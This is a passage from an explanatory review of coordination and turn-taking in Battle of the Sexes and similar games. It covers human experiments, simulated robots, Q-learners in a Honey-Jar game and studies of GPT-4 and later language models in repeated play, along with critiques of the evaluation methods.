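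In the simultaneous version, each player chose a target without seeing the other's choice and then watched their triangle travel to it. In the continuous version, players could change direction at any moment. If one player reached a target while the other was inside a ring around it, both earned nothing. Otherwise, the player who reached the target earned its value, and the other automatically received the value of the remaining target.

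The researchers scored each pair in three ways. Efficiency is the share of the available money that the pair earned, which here equals the share of rounds without a collision. Fairness is based on how many times each player got the better target, and equals the smaller count divided by the larger. Surprisal measures how hard it is to predict a round from earlier ones, so a low value means a stable pattern.

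| Version | Better target | Pairs | Efficiency | Fairness | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 2 cents | 52 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous | 4 cents | 56 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Continuous | 2 cents | 46 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Continuous | 4 cents | 69 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Even the pairs who chose blindly did much better than the mixed equilibrium, in which they would have avoided each other in 44% of rounds when the better target was worth 2 cents and 32% when it was worth 4 cents. Being able to steer cut the collision rate roughly in half. It also made the results fairer at 4 cents, but the smaller difference at 2 cents was not statistically significant.

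Steering helps because it lets the players revise a choice they would otherwise make blindly. Both triangles moved at the same speed from equal distances, so neither player could get there first. If both head for the 4-cent target, each can see the other coming, and a player who holds course signals that they intend to insist. The other can still turn away and collect 1 cent instead of nothing, without having to reach the second target. One of them has to turn away before the triangles arrive, but the players don't have to guess in advance which one it will be.

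Hawkins and Goldstone measured how much of each round passed before one player turned away. At first, pairs playing for 4 cents held out longer than pairs playing for 2 cents. After about a fifth of the rounds, the high-stakes pairs turned away sooner than the low-stakes pairs, and they increasingly set off for different targets from the start. This explains how the two groups could be equally efficient and fair but differ greatly in stability. Early conflicts led high-stakes pairs to adopt a lasting pattern, while many low-stakes pairs settled each round as it came.

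The researchers offer this as a conjecture, and a stable pattern can be unfair if one player always takes the better target. But the result adds to the experiments on turn-taking in Battle of the Sexes, where Zhao found that people need a cue to switch when a game has no rounds. Here the players had rounds to mark whose turn it was and movement to settle disagreements.

### Robots with a reflex for avoiding each other

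In *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions* (2020), Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues built artificial agents to reproduce these results. Each agent is a simulated two-wheeled robot with two layers of control.

The reactive layer works within a round. It uses the robot's sensors to steer it towards the two targets and away from the other robot, turning more sharply the closer they are. The designers set these reflexes, and they do not change. The adaptive layer works between rounds. It registers whether the last round brought the high reward, the low reward or a tie, and learns from its rewards which of three actions to take next: go for the high target, go for the low one, or let the reflexes steer. When it picks a target, it switches off the robot's attraction to the other target. A robot can therefore learn a turn-taking rule, such as going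 for the low target after winning the high one. In the simultaneous version the robots have nothing to react to, so only the adaptive layer operates.

The researchers tuned the learning settings to fit the human data and ran 50 pairs of robots in each of the four conditions. In the continuous version, the robots' efficiency was 0.86 with the smaller stakes and 0.88 with the larger, close to the human 0.84. Their fairness was within about 0.01 of the human averages in all four conditions. Like people, the robots were most stable when they could steer and the stakes were high, and some pairs settled into taking turns while in others one robot always won.

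In the simultaneous version, the robots' efficiency was only 0.45 and 0.46, against about 0.70 for people. Two robots that chose targets by tossing coins would have reached 0.5, so learning had not helped the robots avoid each other. The robots' behaviour was much less predictable than people's, with a surprisal between 1.09 and 1.18 in every condition. Freire and colleagues think that people can grasp the idea of taking turns as a whole, while the robots have to learn separately what to do after each kind of result.

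The good scores depend on both layers. In the continuous version, robots with only the reflexes had an efficiency of 0.46 to 0.51, and robots with only the learning layer had 0.45 to 0.46. The layers do better together because the learned choice often sends the robots to different targets, and the reflexes prevent many of the remaining collisions.

The match with people is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the settings to fit the same data and gave the robots a reflex to avoid each other in a game where avoidance is the right strategy. In Battle of the Sexes, that reflex would keep the players apart when they need to meet. Freire and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest tuning the reflex to attract instead, but then the designer has to know the game in advance.

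### A jar of honey and a measure of turns

When more than two agents take turns, they need an order as well as a willingness to wait. *The Coordination Gap* studies this problem in the Honey-Jar Game. A companion paper by the same researchers, *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), examines the game further and describes it as a group of bear cubs who share one jar of honey and cannot communicate. Each cub has its own path of three positions, with the jar at the end. At every step each cub moves forward or stays put, and an episode normally ends when at least one cub reaches the jar.

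A cub that arrives alone gets 100 points. If several but not all arrive together, each gets a small fixed amount, which with *n* cubs is 100/*n* under one rule and 100/*n*² under another. If all arrive together, they get nothing. Cubs that have not arrived also get nothing.

*Alternation Measures for the Evaluation of Selfish Agents’ Turn-Taking* (Papadopoulos and Sanchez-Fibla, 2021) presented this game as a multi-player Battle of the Exes. The later papers changed the name. Papadopoulos and colleagues now describe the game as essentially a congestion game, in which a resource loses value as more agents use it, and not a strict extension of the Battle of the Exes.

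Even with two players, an agent's reason to yield depends on whether yielding earns more than a collision. In Battle of the Exes, a player who yields to an insistent partner gets 7 instead of 0. In the Honey-Jar Game, a cub that waits gets 0, the same as in a collision. Waiting therefore gains the cub nothing within the episode, so it has a reason to wait only if it expects a turn later.

The ideal outcome in these papers is perfect alternation, in which each of the *n* agents wins alone exactly once in every run of *n* consecutive episodes. To measure how close a group comes, the researchers slide a window of *n* episodes along the record, score each position of the window and take the average. They define six such scores. The main one, called complete alternation or CALT, gives a window the score

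(*f*/*τ*)² × [(*n* − *Y*₁) + … + (*n* − *Y*ₙ)] / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

where *f* is the number of different agents that reached the jar in the window, *τ* is the total number of arrivals and *Y*ₖ is the number of arrivals in its *k*th episode. The first factor falls when the same agents keep arriving, and the second falls when agents collide.

If two agents, A and B, never collide and win four times each, the second factor is always 1. A two-episode window scores (2/2)² = 1 if the winners differ and (1/2)² = 0.25 if the same agent wins twice.

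| Winners | Windows with different winners | Windows with the same winner | CALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB | 7 | 0 | 7/7 = 1 |
| AAAABBBB | 1 | 6 | 2.5/7 ≈ 0.36 |

Both sequences use every episode and give the agents equal totals, so the usual efficiency and fairness measures equal 1 for both. CALT distinguishes them because B waits four episodes for its first win in the second sequence. Whether this wait is a failure depends on the application. It would matter a great deal for two cars at a narrow bridge, but it might not for two investors who share a profit over a year.

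### What random play would score

A CALT of 0.36 is hard to interpret without knowing what agents would score if they had learned nothing. *The Coordination Gap* derives this baseline from probability theory for agents that choose at random between moving and staying. With two agents, both arrive at the same step in 5/27 of episodes, and one arrives alone in the other 22/27 (81%), with each equally likely to win. Two consecutive episodes can turn out in four ways.

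| Two consecutive episodes | Probability | CALT score |
|---|---|---|
| Different agents win alone | 33% | 1 |
| The same agent wins alone twice | 33% | 0.25 |
| One win and one collision | 30% | 0.22 |
| Two collisions | 3% | 0 |

Agents acting at random score about 0.48 on average, and the researchers measured 0.486 in a simulation of 10,000 episodes. Two agents can therefore score nearly half the maximum without coordinating. The block sequence AAAABBBB scores lower even though it wastes no reward, so a score below the random level shows poor rotation but not necessarily lost reward.

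The random level also depends on group size. It falls to 0.111 with ten agents, because collisions become common and a window of ten episodes rarely includes a win for every agent. A CALT of 0.2 would therefore be much worse than chance for two agents but well above chance for ten.

### Fair totals and poor turn-taking

The researchers trained independent Q-learners, each with its own table of estimates, in groups of two to ten. Training lasted from 1,000 episodes for two agents to 385,281 for ten. At first the agents acted at random 90% of the time, and this share fell to 0.4% over the first three quarters of training. The next table gives the results for agents that could see only everyone's position, with tied agents receiving 100/*n*. Reward fairness measures how evenly the agents' total rewards are spread, and efficiency is the share of available reward they collected.

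| Agents | Reward fairness: learners | Reward fairness: random | Efficiency: learners | Efficiency: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The learners' alternation scores were lower than those of random play in groups of every size. With two agents, one came to dominate, and the reward fairness score reflected this. With three or more, however, reward fairness was above 0.9, which would normally be considered a success.

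Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that conventional measures conceal the failure. This is true of reward fairness, because agents receive equal totals if they collide equally often. The conclusion is less convincing for efficiency, because the learners in this condition also collected less reward than random agents at every group size, and comparing the two would have revealed the failure. The random baseline therefore did much to expose the problem, and it is useful with the older measures too.

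Other agents were trained with access to who had won the previous episode. The table shows how far each kind of agent fell below random play on CALT and on a second measure, exclusive alternation (EALT). For each window, EALT is the number of episodes with a sole winner times the number of different agents that reached the jar, divided by *n*².

| Agents | CALT, no memory | CALT, memory | EALT, no memory | EALT, memory |
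|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −35% | −34% | −20% | −21% |
| 3 | −63% | −60% | −63% | −63% |
| 5 | −76% | −74% | −79% | −76% |
| 8 | −83% | −68% | −88% | −57% |
| 10 | −85% | −57% | −92% | −10% |

*The Coordination Gap* reports a shortfall on CALT of 34% to 74% for agents with memory. Agents without memory fell further behind as the group grew, with their largest shortfall, 92%, on EALT. Memory made almost no difference in groups of two or three. In groups of eight and ten, agents with memory came closer to the random level than those without, especially on EALT.

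This partial recovery has two possible explanations. *The Coordination Gap* credits memory with reducing the failure. The companion paper points out that adding the last winner multiplies the situations an agent can face, so agents in large groups may never encounter many of them in training. They would then behave more erratically and spread their wins around as random agents do. The second explanation fits the results better, because the agents' scores moved towards the random score and never passed it on either measure.

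Expressing the shortfall as a percentage of a shrinking baseline can also exaggerate the trend. As a share of the distance between random play and perfect alternation, the CALT deficit of agents without memory shrinks from 33% with two agents to 11% with ten. The learners score below chance on both measures, but large groups do worse than small ones only on the first.

### The payoff rule, the learner and what it can see

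The reward for a tie does not explain the failure to take turns. The researchers tried both 100/*n* and 100/*n*², and the scores differed by only a few per cent. They also tried dividing the 100 points equally among the agents that arrived, which lowered CALT by 9.8% with three agents and by almost nothing with eight or ten. With two agents, where a collision now earned each agent 50 points instead of nothing, CALT dropped from 0.315 to 0.230. However, an agent that waits receives nothing under all three rules, so these checks do not show how the same learners would do if yielding earned points, as it does in Battle of the Exes.

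Another objection is that tabular Q-learning is too simple. *The Coordination Gap* reports one test of a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network. In a group of three agents, the deep Q-network had a CALT of 0.126, compared with 0.134 for tabular Q-learning and 0.359 for random play.

That test provides little evidence about better learners, because these agents could see only positions. Every episode starts from the same positions, so agents that follow fixed rules without randomising will run the same race every time, with the same winner or the same collision. Repeating one outcome can earn a CALT of at most 1/*n*², or 0.11 for three agents. *The Coordination Gap* argues that agents with and without memory could have used a rotating policy, but without memory they could rotate only by continually changing their rules. No learning algorithm could have settled on a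 policy of taking turns from positions alone.

The agents with memory are a fairer test because they could have alternated perfectly by following a simple rule, which was to wait after winning and go after the other agent had won. The rule works once one agent has won an episode alone, and random moves early in training would have produced that first win. Yet the agents with memory scored 0.322, almost the same as agents that could not have followed the rule. The researchers' explanation is that an agent that waits is rewarded only in a later episode, and independent learners struggle to connect the two. They used a single set of learning settings throughout and present the result as a documented failure, not as a limit on what Q-learning can do.

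Earlier work supports that caution. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite experiments by Gasparrini and Sanchez-Fibla in which loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, encouraged independent Q-learners to take turns in games like Battle of the Exes. They also cite a study by Puig Camps that found turn-taking was a typical result in computer versions of the game.

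## GPT-4 in the ten-round game

A large language model can play Battle of the Sexes without any training on the game. It has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, so a researcher can describe the rules in words and ask for a choice. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) introduced the game as a test for these models. Its results are now dated. A 2023 preprint of the same title covered three OpenAI models, and the strongest model in the published version is still GPT-4, also from 2023.

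### The rules and the record as text

The payoffs matched the running example, with football in place of Bach and ballet in place of Stravinsky. In each round, the prompt listed the four possible results and the points for each, stated that the model would play ten rounds with the same partner, and gave a record of both players' previous choices and points. It labelled the two options J and F so that the model could not rely on associations with football or ballet.

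Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002), Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. Each model answered with a single token, which is a word or piece of a word. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so each model always gave its most probable answer. The models played each other and three fixed strategies: always choosing football, always choosing ballet, and alternating between the two, starting with the other player's favourite.

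The researchers chose this game after surveying 144 two-by-two games in six families. GPT-4 earned 99% of the maximum in games with one outcome that suits both players, 87% in the Prisoner's Dilemma family, and 80% in the "biased" family, which includes Battle of the Sexes. The maximum is what a player would earn if both always chose that player's favourite outcome. Two players who alternated perfectly in the running example would score only 85% each. A low score in this family can therefore reflect fair sharing as well as failed coordination, and the games against fixed strategies are more informative.

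### Insisting against a partner who takes turns

GPT-4 did not follow the alternating partner. It chose its own favourite in all ten rounds, so the two met in five.

| Response to an alternating partner | GPT-4's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|
| Always insist (what GPT-4 did) | 50 | 35 |
| Always yield | 35 | 50 |
| Follow the pattern | 85 | 85 |

Insisting was better than yielding every time, but it cost GPT-4 35 points compared with following the pattern, and it cost the partner 50.

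Akata and colleagues tested whether the prompt's wording caused GPT-4's failure to alternate. They changed the order of the options, used other pairs of letters, and described the payoffs as dollars or coins instead of points. GPT-4 still chose its favourite every time and matched its partner's choice in half the rounds. It also failed to alternate when the prompt presented the game as a cooking competition or a collaborative project. When they changed the payoffs step by step until GPT-4's favourite was the other option, GPT-4 switched to that option and chose it every time.

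These checks used the alternating partner, and GPT-4 was less consistent with other partners. As player 1 with a partner who always chose ballet, it gave in six times in ten rounds. As player 2 with a partner who always chose football, it never gave in and earned nothing, when giving in every round would have earned it 70 points. The two roles have mirror-image payoffs, so the difference probably comes from the labels or the order of the options.

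Two of the weaker models, Llama 2 70B and text-davinci-002, coordinated well simply because they chose football, the option listed first, in every round, whichever player they were. Two copies of Llama 2 therefore met every time, while two copies of GPT-4 met in only 60% of rounds. The researchers had excluded several smaller models from the main experiments for almost always choosing the first option, but two of the five remaining models did the same in this game.

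### When insisting pays

Insisting can raise a player's score against a partner who adapts, as the earlier simulations of stubborn agents showed. *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) tested this approach with a strategy called Bully, which always plays the action that gives it the highest score if the partner responds with its own best action. Bully played Chicken against Q-learners. A player scored 3.5 for insisting against a partner who yielded, 3 if both yielded, 1.5 for yielding alone and 1 if both insisted. Bully averaged about 3.37. A second strategy, Godfather, which offered mutual yielding and punished partners who refused, averaged at most 2.95.

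Those games lasted 30,000 rounds, and Littman and Stone counted only the last 5,000, so the rounds Bully lost while its partner was still learning did not affect its score. Ten rounds leave much less time to recover a loss. In the running example, a player who insists earns 90 points if the partner gives way after one failed round and 80 if the partner gives way after two, compared with 85 from alternating. If the partner would otherwise never compromise, the alternative is to yield in every round, which earns 70. Insisting then earns more if the partner gives way after one or two failed rounds, and the same after three.

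None of this applies to the alternating strategy, because its choices depend only on the round number. GPT-4 had no information about this at the start, so repeating its preferred option for a few rounds would have been a reasonable experiment. But the results soon showed that the partner kept returning to the other option, however often GPT-4 chose differently.

GPT-4 was just as persistent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it did well. When one partner defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. This raised GPT-4's score because the partner kept cooperating anyway. In Battle of the Sexes, however, GPT-4 earned nothing in half the rounds because it insisted on its preferred option while its partner alternated.

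### Predicting the pattern without following it

Akata and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 failed to alternate because it did not recognise the pattern. They asked it to predict the alternating partner's next choice. GPT-4 predicted correctly from round 5 onwards when the prompt still described it as a player, and from round 3 when the prompt presented the same history as a game between two other players.

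The two tests differ only slightly, in the predictions for rounds 3 and 4. A correct prediction in round 3 is weak evidence on its own, since two rounds are barely enough to establish a pattern. The main finding is that GPT-4 predicted every later round correctly in both tests but kept choosing its own favourite.

GPT-4 earned 50 points. If it had chosen its favourite in the first four rounds and then followed its own predictions, it would have earned 71, because it would have met its partner in rounds 6, 8 and 10 as well as in the five odd-numbered rounds. Of the 35 points it lost, it lost 21 after it could predict the pattern and 14 before.

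Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, give names to the two abilities. "Theory of mind" usually means the ability to work out what others think, want or will do. They call predicting another agent's behaviour *literal* theory of mind, and adapting one's own behaviour to that agent *functional* theory of mind. They measure the second by regret, the reward that the best response to the partner would have earned minus the reward the agent actually earned:

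regret = (*r*₁* − *r*₁) + … + (*r*ₜ* − *r*ₜ),

where *r*ₜ is the agent's reward in round *t* and *r*ₜ* is the reward from the best response. By this measure, GPT-4's regret against the alternating partner was 85 − 50 = 35, or 3.5 points a round. Following its predictions from round 5 would have reduced this to 1.4.

The same gap between predicting a partner's moves and acting on those predictions appeared in an even simpler test. Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. Llama 2 70B predicted 97% of the partner's moves correctly. If it had acted on its predictions, it would have scored only 0.05 points a round less than perfect play. It actually scored 0.97 points a round less, about the same as choosing at random.

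Riemer and colleagues argue that a language model may reason differently when the question changes. Researchers therefore cannot, in their view, assume that a model will use its prediction of a partner's move when choosing its own, though it is natural to assume this of a person who expects a partner to go to the ballet. A correct answer about the partner is then weak evidence of how the model will play.

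People are not fully consistent either. In *Stated beliefs and play in normal-form games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker (2008) had people play 14 games with three options per player and state what they expected their opponents to do. On average, people failed to choose the best response to their stated expectations in almost half of the games. But they played each game only once, so they had no repeated pattern to rely on, whereas GPT-4 failed to use a simple pattern written out in its prompt.

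*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this problem the knowing-doing gap. Models newer than GPT-4 still have it. On the hard tasks in *EnactToM* (2026), seven of them correctly answered an average of 45% of questions about their partners' beliefs, but none could complete the tasks reliably. The weak point can vary, however. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 made better choices when it was told its opponent's beliefs, but had more trouble inferring them from the opponent's moves.

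### Predicting first, then choosing

If GPT-4 could predict its partner's choices but did not use the predictions, a simple remedy was to make prediction part of the decision. Akata and colleagues called this method social chain-of-thought prompting. It extends chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

1. The prompt asks GPT-4 to predict which option its partner will choose.
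2. GPT-4 then chooses its own option in light of that prediction.

With this method, GPT-4 began alternating in round 5, the same round from which it had correctly predicted the pattern. It met its partner in eight of the ten rounds and earned the 71 points calculated above.

That result is for GPT-4 as player 1. The full results are more mixed. The next table summarises them as the percentage of rounds in which the players met.

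| Partner | GPT-4 as player 1 | GPT-4 as player 2 | Prompted GPT-4 as player 1 | Prompted GPT-4 as player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always insists | 60% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Always yields | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Alternates | 50% | 50% | 80% | 30% |

As player 2, the prompted model did worse with the alternating partner than GPT-4 did without the prompt. It met its partner in only three rounds, which can earn at most 30 points, compared with 50 for always insisting on its preferred option. Averaged over the two roles, the prompt raised the meeting rate only from 50% to 55% and barely changed the points.

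The opening move caused part of the trouble. The prompted model coordinated in all ten rounds with a partner who always insisted, so as player 2 it must have begun by yielding. The alternating strategy also begins by yielding, so the two failed to coordinate in round 1. The later failures are harder to explain. The model may have predicted that its partner would repeat the previous choice, which an alternating partner never does.

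The prompt helped much more against a partner who always insisted. GPT-4's score rose from 42 to 63 points as player 1 and from 0 to 70 as player 2. GPT-4 adapted better to its partner, but it did so by learning to give way.

The disadvantage of giving way is clearest when the two versions of GPT-4 play each other. The points below follow from the reported meeting rates and player 1's choices. They assume that unprompted GPT-4 always chose ballet as player 2, as it did against nearly every other partner.

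| | Player 2: GPT-4 | Player 2: prompted GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: GPT-4** | 42, 60 | 100, 70 |
| **Player 1: prompted GPT-4** | 63, 90 | 100, 70 |

Giving either player the prompt raised the total score, but the player without the prompt then got its favourite option. Stastny and colleagues found the same weakness in their flexible agents. When both models had the prompt, they both chose football in every round, so they reached the highest possible total of 170 points but never took turns.

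It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from predicting the partner's choice, because the prompted model had an extra step before choosing, while the unprompted model had to answer in a single token. A fairer comparison would let both versions write out some reasoning and ask only one of them to predict its partner's choice.

Asking people to make predictions can also change their play, though not always. In *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, Rutström and Wilcox (2008) had pairs play 36 rounds of a game in which one player wanted their actions to match and the other wanted them to differ. One player could win $3.80 with one action but only $0.20 with the other. Paying this player for accurate predictions changed their play, but asking for predictions without paying for accuracy had no significant effect. The other player, who could win the same amount with either action,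 did not play significantly differently in either case. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that stating a prediction matters when a large payoff attracts a player automatically, because predicting draws attention to the other player's likely action. GPT-4's tendency to choose its favourite looks similar but may have a different cause.

### Playing with people

Akata and colleagues then tested the prompt with 195 people recruited online. Each person played ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in random order. The researchers told participants that their partner might be a person or an artificial agent, but everyone played with GPT-4. They randomly assigned each person to play both games with either the ordinary version or the prompted one. After each game, participants guessed whether their partner had been human. They received £3 plus up to £2 depending on their points.

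| Measure | Estimated effect of the prompt | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' score, Battle of the Sexes | 0.74 | 0.32 to 1.15 |
| Choosing the same option, Battle of the Sexes | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.51 |
| Participants' score, Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | −0.31 to 0.51 |
| Both cooperating, Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.24 | 0.05 to 0.42 |

These regression estimates are not in points or percentages, so they show the direction of an effect better than its practical size. In Battle of the Sexes, people who played with the prompted model coordinated with it more often and earned more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt slightly increased cooperation but had no clear effect on participants' scores.

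People's higher scores in Battle of the Sexes could mean that they and GPT-4 took turns, or that the model gave way, as the prompted version did against unprompted GPT-4. Separating these explanations requires the model's score as well as the person's, or a count of how often each got their favourite outcome.

Participants also mistook the prompted model for a person more often than they did the ordinary one. The estimated effect was 0.54, which lies outside the paper's printed 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.42. That interval may be a copying error, because it is identical to the one for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reported test statistic implies an interval of about 0.41 to 0.67, which would make the effect clear.

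In *AI Meets Game Theory*, a press release from Helmholtz Munich, where she works, Elif Akata said that participants "often couldn't tell they were playing with an AI." The paper shows the share of "human" guesses in a chart but does not give the percentages in its text. Participants also had very little evidence to judge by, since they saw only ten choices between two options. A partner whose choices look human in such a short game would not necessarily pass for a person in conversation.

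### Limits of the comparison with human play

Akata and colleagues describe alternation as "not a straightforward equilibrium". This is true in the sense that players can't alternate within a single round, but a fixed schedule of turns is an equilibrium of the ten-round game, as proved earlier. Even a completely selfish player would have followed this partner's alternation, because doing so earned 85 points instead of 50. A lack of manners or fairness therefore doesn't explain GPT-4's failure to do so. They note that this failure was bad for GPT-4 as well as its partner.

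The alternating strategy is also a rather idealised model of a person, because it takes turns from the first round and never reacts to what its partner does. Most of Arifovic and Ledyard's human pairs did not alternate, and those that did took several rounds on average to begin. Two copies of the strategy would choose different options in all ten rounds, because each starts with the other's favourite.

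The study shows that GPT-4 missed an easy opportunity to coordinate with one kind of partner. It does not show that two people would have coordinated better in ten rounds than two copies of GPT-4, because it did not include pairs of people playing the same game.

Each comparison between models rests on little evidence. At a temperature of 0, replaying a game should produce the same choices, so each result is in effect a single ten-round game, and a difference between 50% and 60% is one round. GPT-4's failure to adapt to the alternating partner is better supported, because it persisted across all the variations in wording, but the prompted model's 80% and 30% had no comparable checks.

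Not every later language model failed in this way. By the end of the repeated games in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to.

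## Later language models in repeated play

Later language models generally coordinate better as a repeated game goes on, but some improve much more than others. *FAIRGAME* compared four models in February 2025 in ten-round games with the payoffs of the running example. Both players in each game ran on the same model and could not exchange messages.

| Model | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
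| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Fairly well coordinated | Almost perfect coordination |
| GPT-4o | Mostly different choices | Moderate coordination |
| Mistral Large | Mostly different choices | Somewhat more failures than successes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Mostly different choices | Mostly different choices |

The researchers assigned each player a "cooperative" or "selfish" personality, which its partner did not know. Coordination and payoffs fell sharply when players were selfish. Even a selfish player gets a higher payoff by giving way to a partner who will not switch, so the word "selfish" seems to have made the models insist on their favourite option regardless of payoff. The averages used for the table include these games, so they may understate how well the models coordinate without an assigned personality.

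The researchers also ran the games in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese, and native speakers corrected the translations. All four models cooperated more in French than in the other languages, although the payoffs were the same.

Counting matched choices does not show whether Claude's pairs took turns or always met at the same place. The paper also scores models on how much their play varies from round to round, and treats variation as a weakness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied the most in Battle of the Sexes. But players who alternate must change their choice every round, so this score would penalise one of the best solutions to the game.

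### A large survey that pools its games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Sixteen of the models, mostly smaller ones, played each other and copies of themselves, five times per pairing. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only against fixed strategies, once each.

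The two versions of Battle of the Sexes both used payoffs of 10 and 7 but swapped which option favoured which player. The partners' fixed strategies were always choosing one option, always choosing the other, and alternating. A player who always chooses its own favoured option will match these partners in 100%, 0% and 50% of rounds, an average of 50%. A player who always chooses the other option, or chooses at random, will also average 50%. A rate well above 50% would show that a model had adapted to its partners, and the games against the alternating partner would show whether newer models still fail against this partner, as GPT-4 did.

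However, neither the paper nor its supplement reports separate results for Battle of the Sexes, though anyone could calculate them from the round-by-round data Affonso has published. The paper's coordination rates, which run from 0.62 to 0.85, pool six games: the two versions of Battle of the Sexes, two of Stag Hunt, a game of converging on an obvious option, and Matching Pennies.

Matching Pennies doesn't belong in this average, because two players who both play it well match only half the time. Pooling could also hide large differences between models in Battle of the Sexes. Suppose a model matches its partner half the time in Matching Pennies and every time in the Stag Hunts and the obvious-option game. If all six games count equally, a pooled rate of 0.62 would mean that it coordinated in 11% of rounds in Battle of the Sexes, and a rate of 0.85 would mean 80%. Affonso concludes that models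 from different developers have converged on similar coordination behaviour, but the narrow range of pooled rates is weak evidence of this for games with a conflict of interest.

The models differed much more in games where players are tempted to defect. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. These results are weak evidence of how the models would play Battle of the Sexes, because habits that work in one game can fail in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 4.5% after its partner had defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. In Battle of the Sexes, a player who copied the last choice of an alternating partner would fail to match it in every round after the first, while choosing the opposite would match it in all of those rounds.

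The end of the game also matters less. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of games in round 9 but in none in round 10, when its partner could no longer retaliate. In Battle of the Sexes, a model gains nothing by defecting in the last round, so it has no reason to stop taking turns.

### Predicting one move and planning many

With social chain-of-thought prompting, a model predicts its partner's next move before choosing its own. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proves that two players who use this method will eventually reach a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, provided that their predictions become accurate. If both predict correctly and each chooses the best reply for the present round, their choices are by definition such an equilibrium.

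A stage-game equilibrium can still be a bad result over many rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who consider only the next move will defect however well they predict each other. Suppose one player's partner cooperates until betrayed and then always defects. With the payoffs given earlier, that player earns 70 points over ten rounds by always cooperating, but only 37 by always defecting (10 in the first round and 3 in each of the other nine). A player who considers only the next move ignores the benefit of cooperating because it comes in later rounds.

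Looking one move ahead is less of a handicap in Battle of the Sexes. Whenever both players choose the same concert, they are at an equilibrium of the single-round game, so a player who correctly predicts an alternating partner's next move will go to the same concert and thereby take turns. Kang calculates that for a cooperative pattern to be worth following, the probability of another round must be at least 40% in the Prisoner's Dilemma but can be zero in Battle of the Sexes, which Kang calls "a degenerate case".

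Players who predict only one move at a time cannot choose between patterns of play over several rounds. Two such players who expect each other at Bach will keep meeting there, even if both would rather take turns for fairness. They will also never accept a loss now to change what their partner does later.

### Posterior-sampling best response

Kang proposes a method that considers whole strategies instead of single moves. It is called posterior-sampling best response, after the "posterior", a set of probabilities updated in light of the evidence. In each round the agent does the following:

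1. **Infer.** It compares its partner's past choices with a list of possible strategies and judges how likely each one is.
2. **Sample.** It draws one strategy from the list at random, with likelier strategies drawn more often.
3. **Compare plans.** It simulates each of its own possible strategies against the sampled one over future rounds and adds up the payoffs, usually giving later rounds less weight.
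4. **Act.** It makes the first move of the best plan. In the next round it starts again with one more observation.

For Battle of the Sexes, Kang lists eight strategies, all fixed patterns: always Bach, always Stravinsky, alternation starting with either concert, and four longer cycles that start with Bach, such as Bach–Stravinsky–Stravinsky.

The method would work as follows with the alternating partner that GPT-4 failed to follow. Suppose an agent playing as player 1 starts by treating all eight strategies as equally likely. Its best reply to any of them is to match that strategy's choices.

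| Partner's choices so far | Strategies that still fit | Chance of meeting next round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 75% |
| Bach | 6 | 33% |
| Bach, Stravinsky | 2 | 50% |
| Bach, Stravinsky, Bach | 1 | 100% |

Such an agent would coordinate with its partner in 8.6 of 10 rounds on average and earn about 73 points. GPT-4 earned 50, or 71 with the prediction prompt. The agent has an advantage, though, because its list has only eight strategies and includes the exact one its partner uses.

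Sampling a single strategy is riskier than weighing them all, but Kang proves a limit on the cost. If the strategies have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and payoffs run from 0 to 1, the agent loses at most

*D* = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

compared with the best plan for its beliefs as a whole. *D* is the chance that two independent draws from the list would pick different strategies. With two equally likely strategies it is 0.5. With probabilities of 99% and 1% it is about 0.02, and it reaches zero when only one strategy remains. Kang chose to study sampling because experiments suggest that language models behave more like agents who sample a hypothesis and act on it than like agents who calculate the best action exactly.

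### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem covers games with no fixed last round, in which players can see all past choices. If every player uses this method, then with probability 1 their play eventually comes as close as one likes to an equilibrium of the rest of the game. In this approximate equilibrium, no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. The theorem depends mainly on four assumptions.

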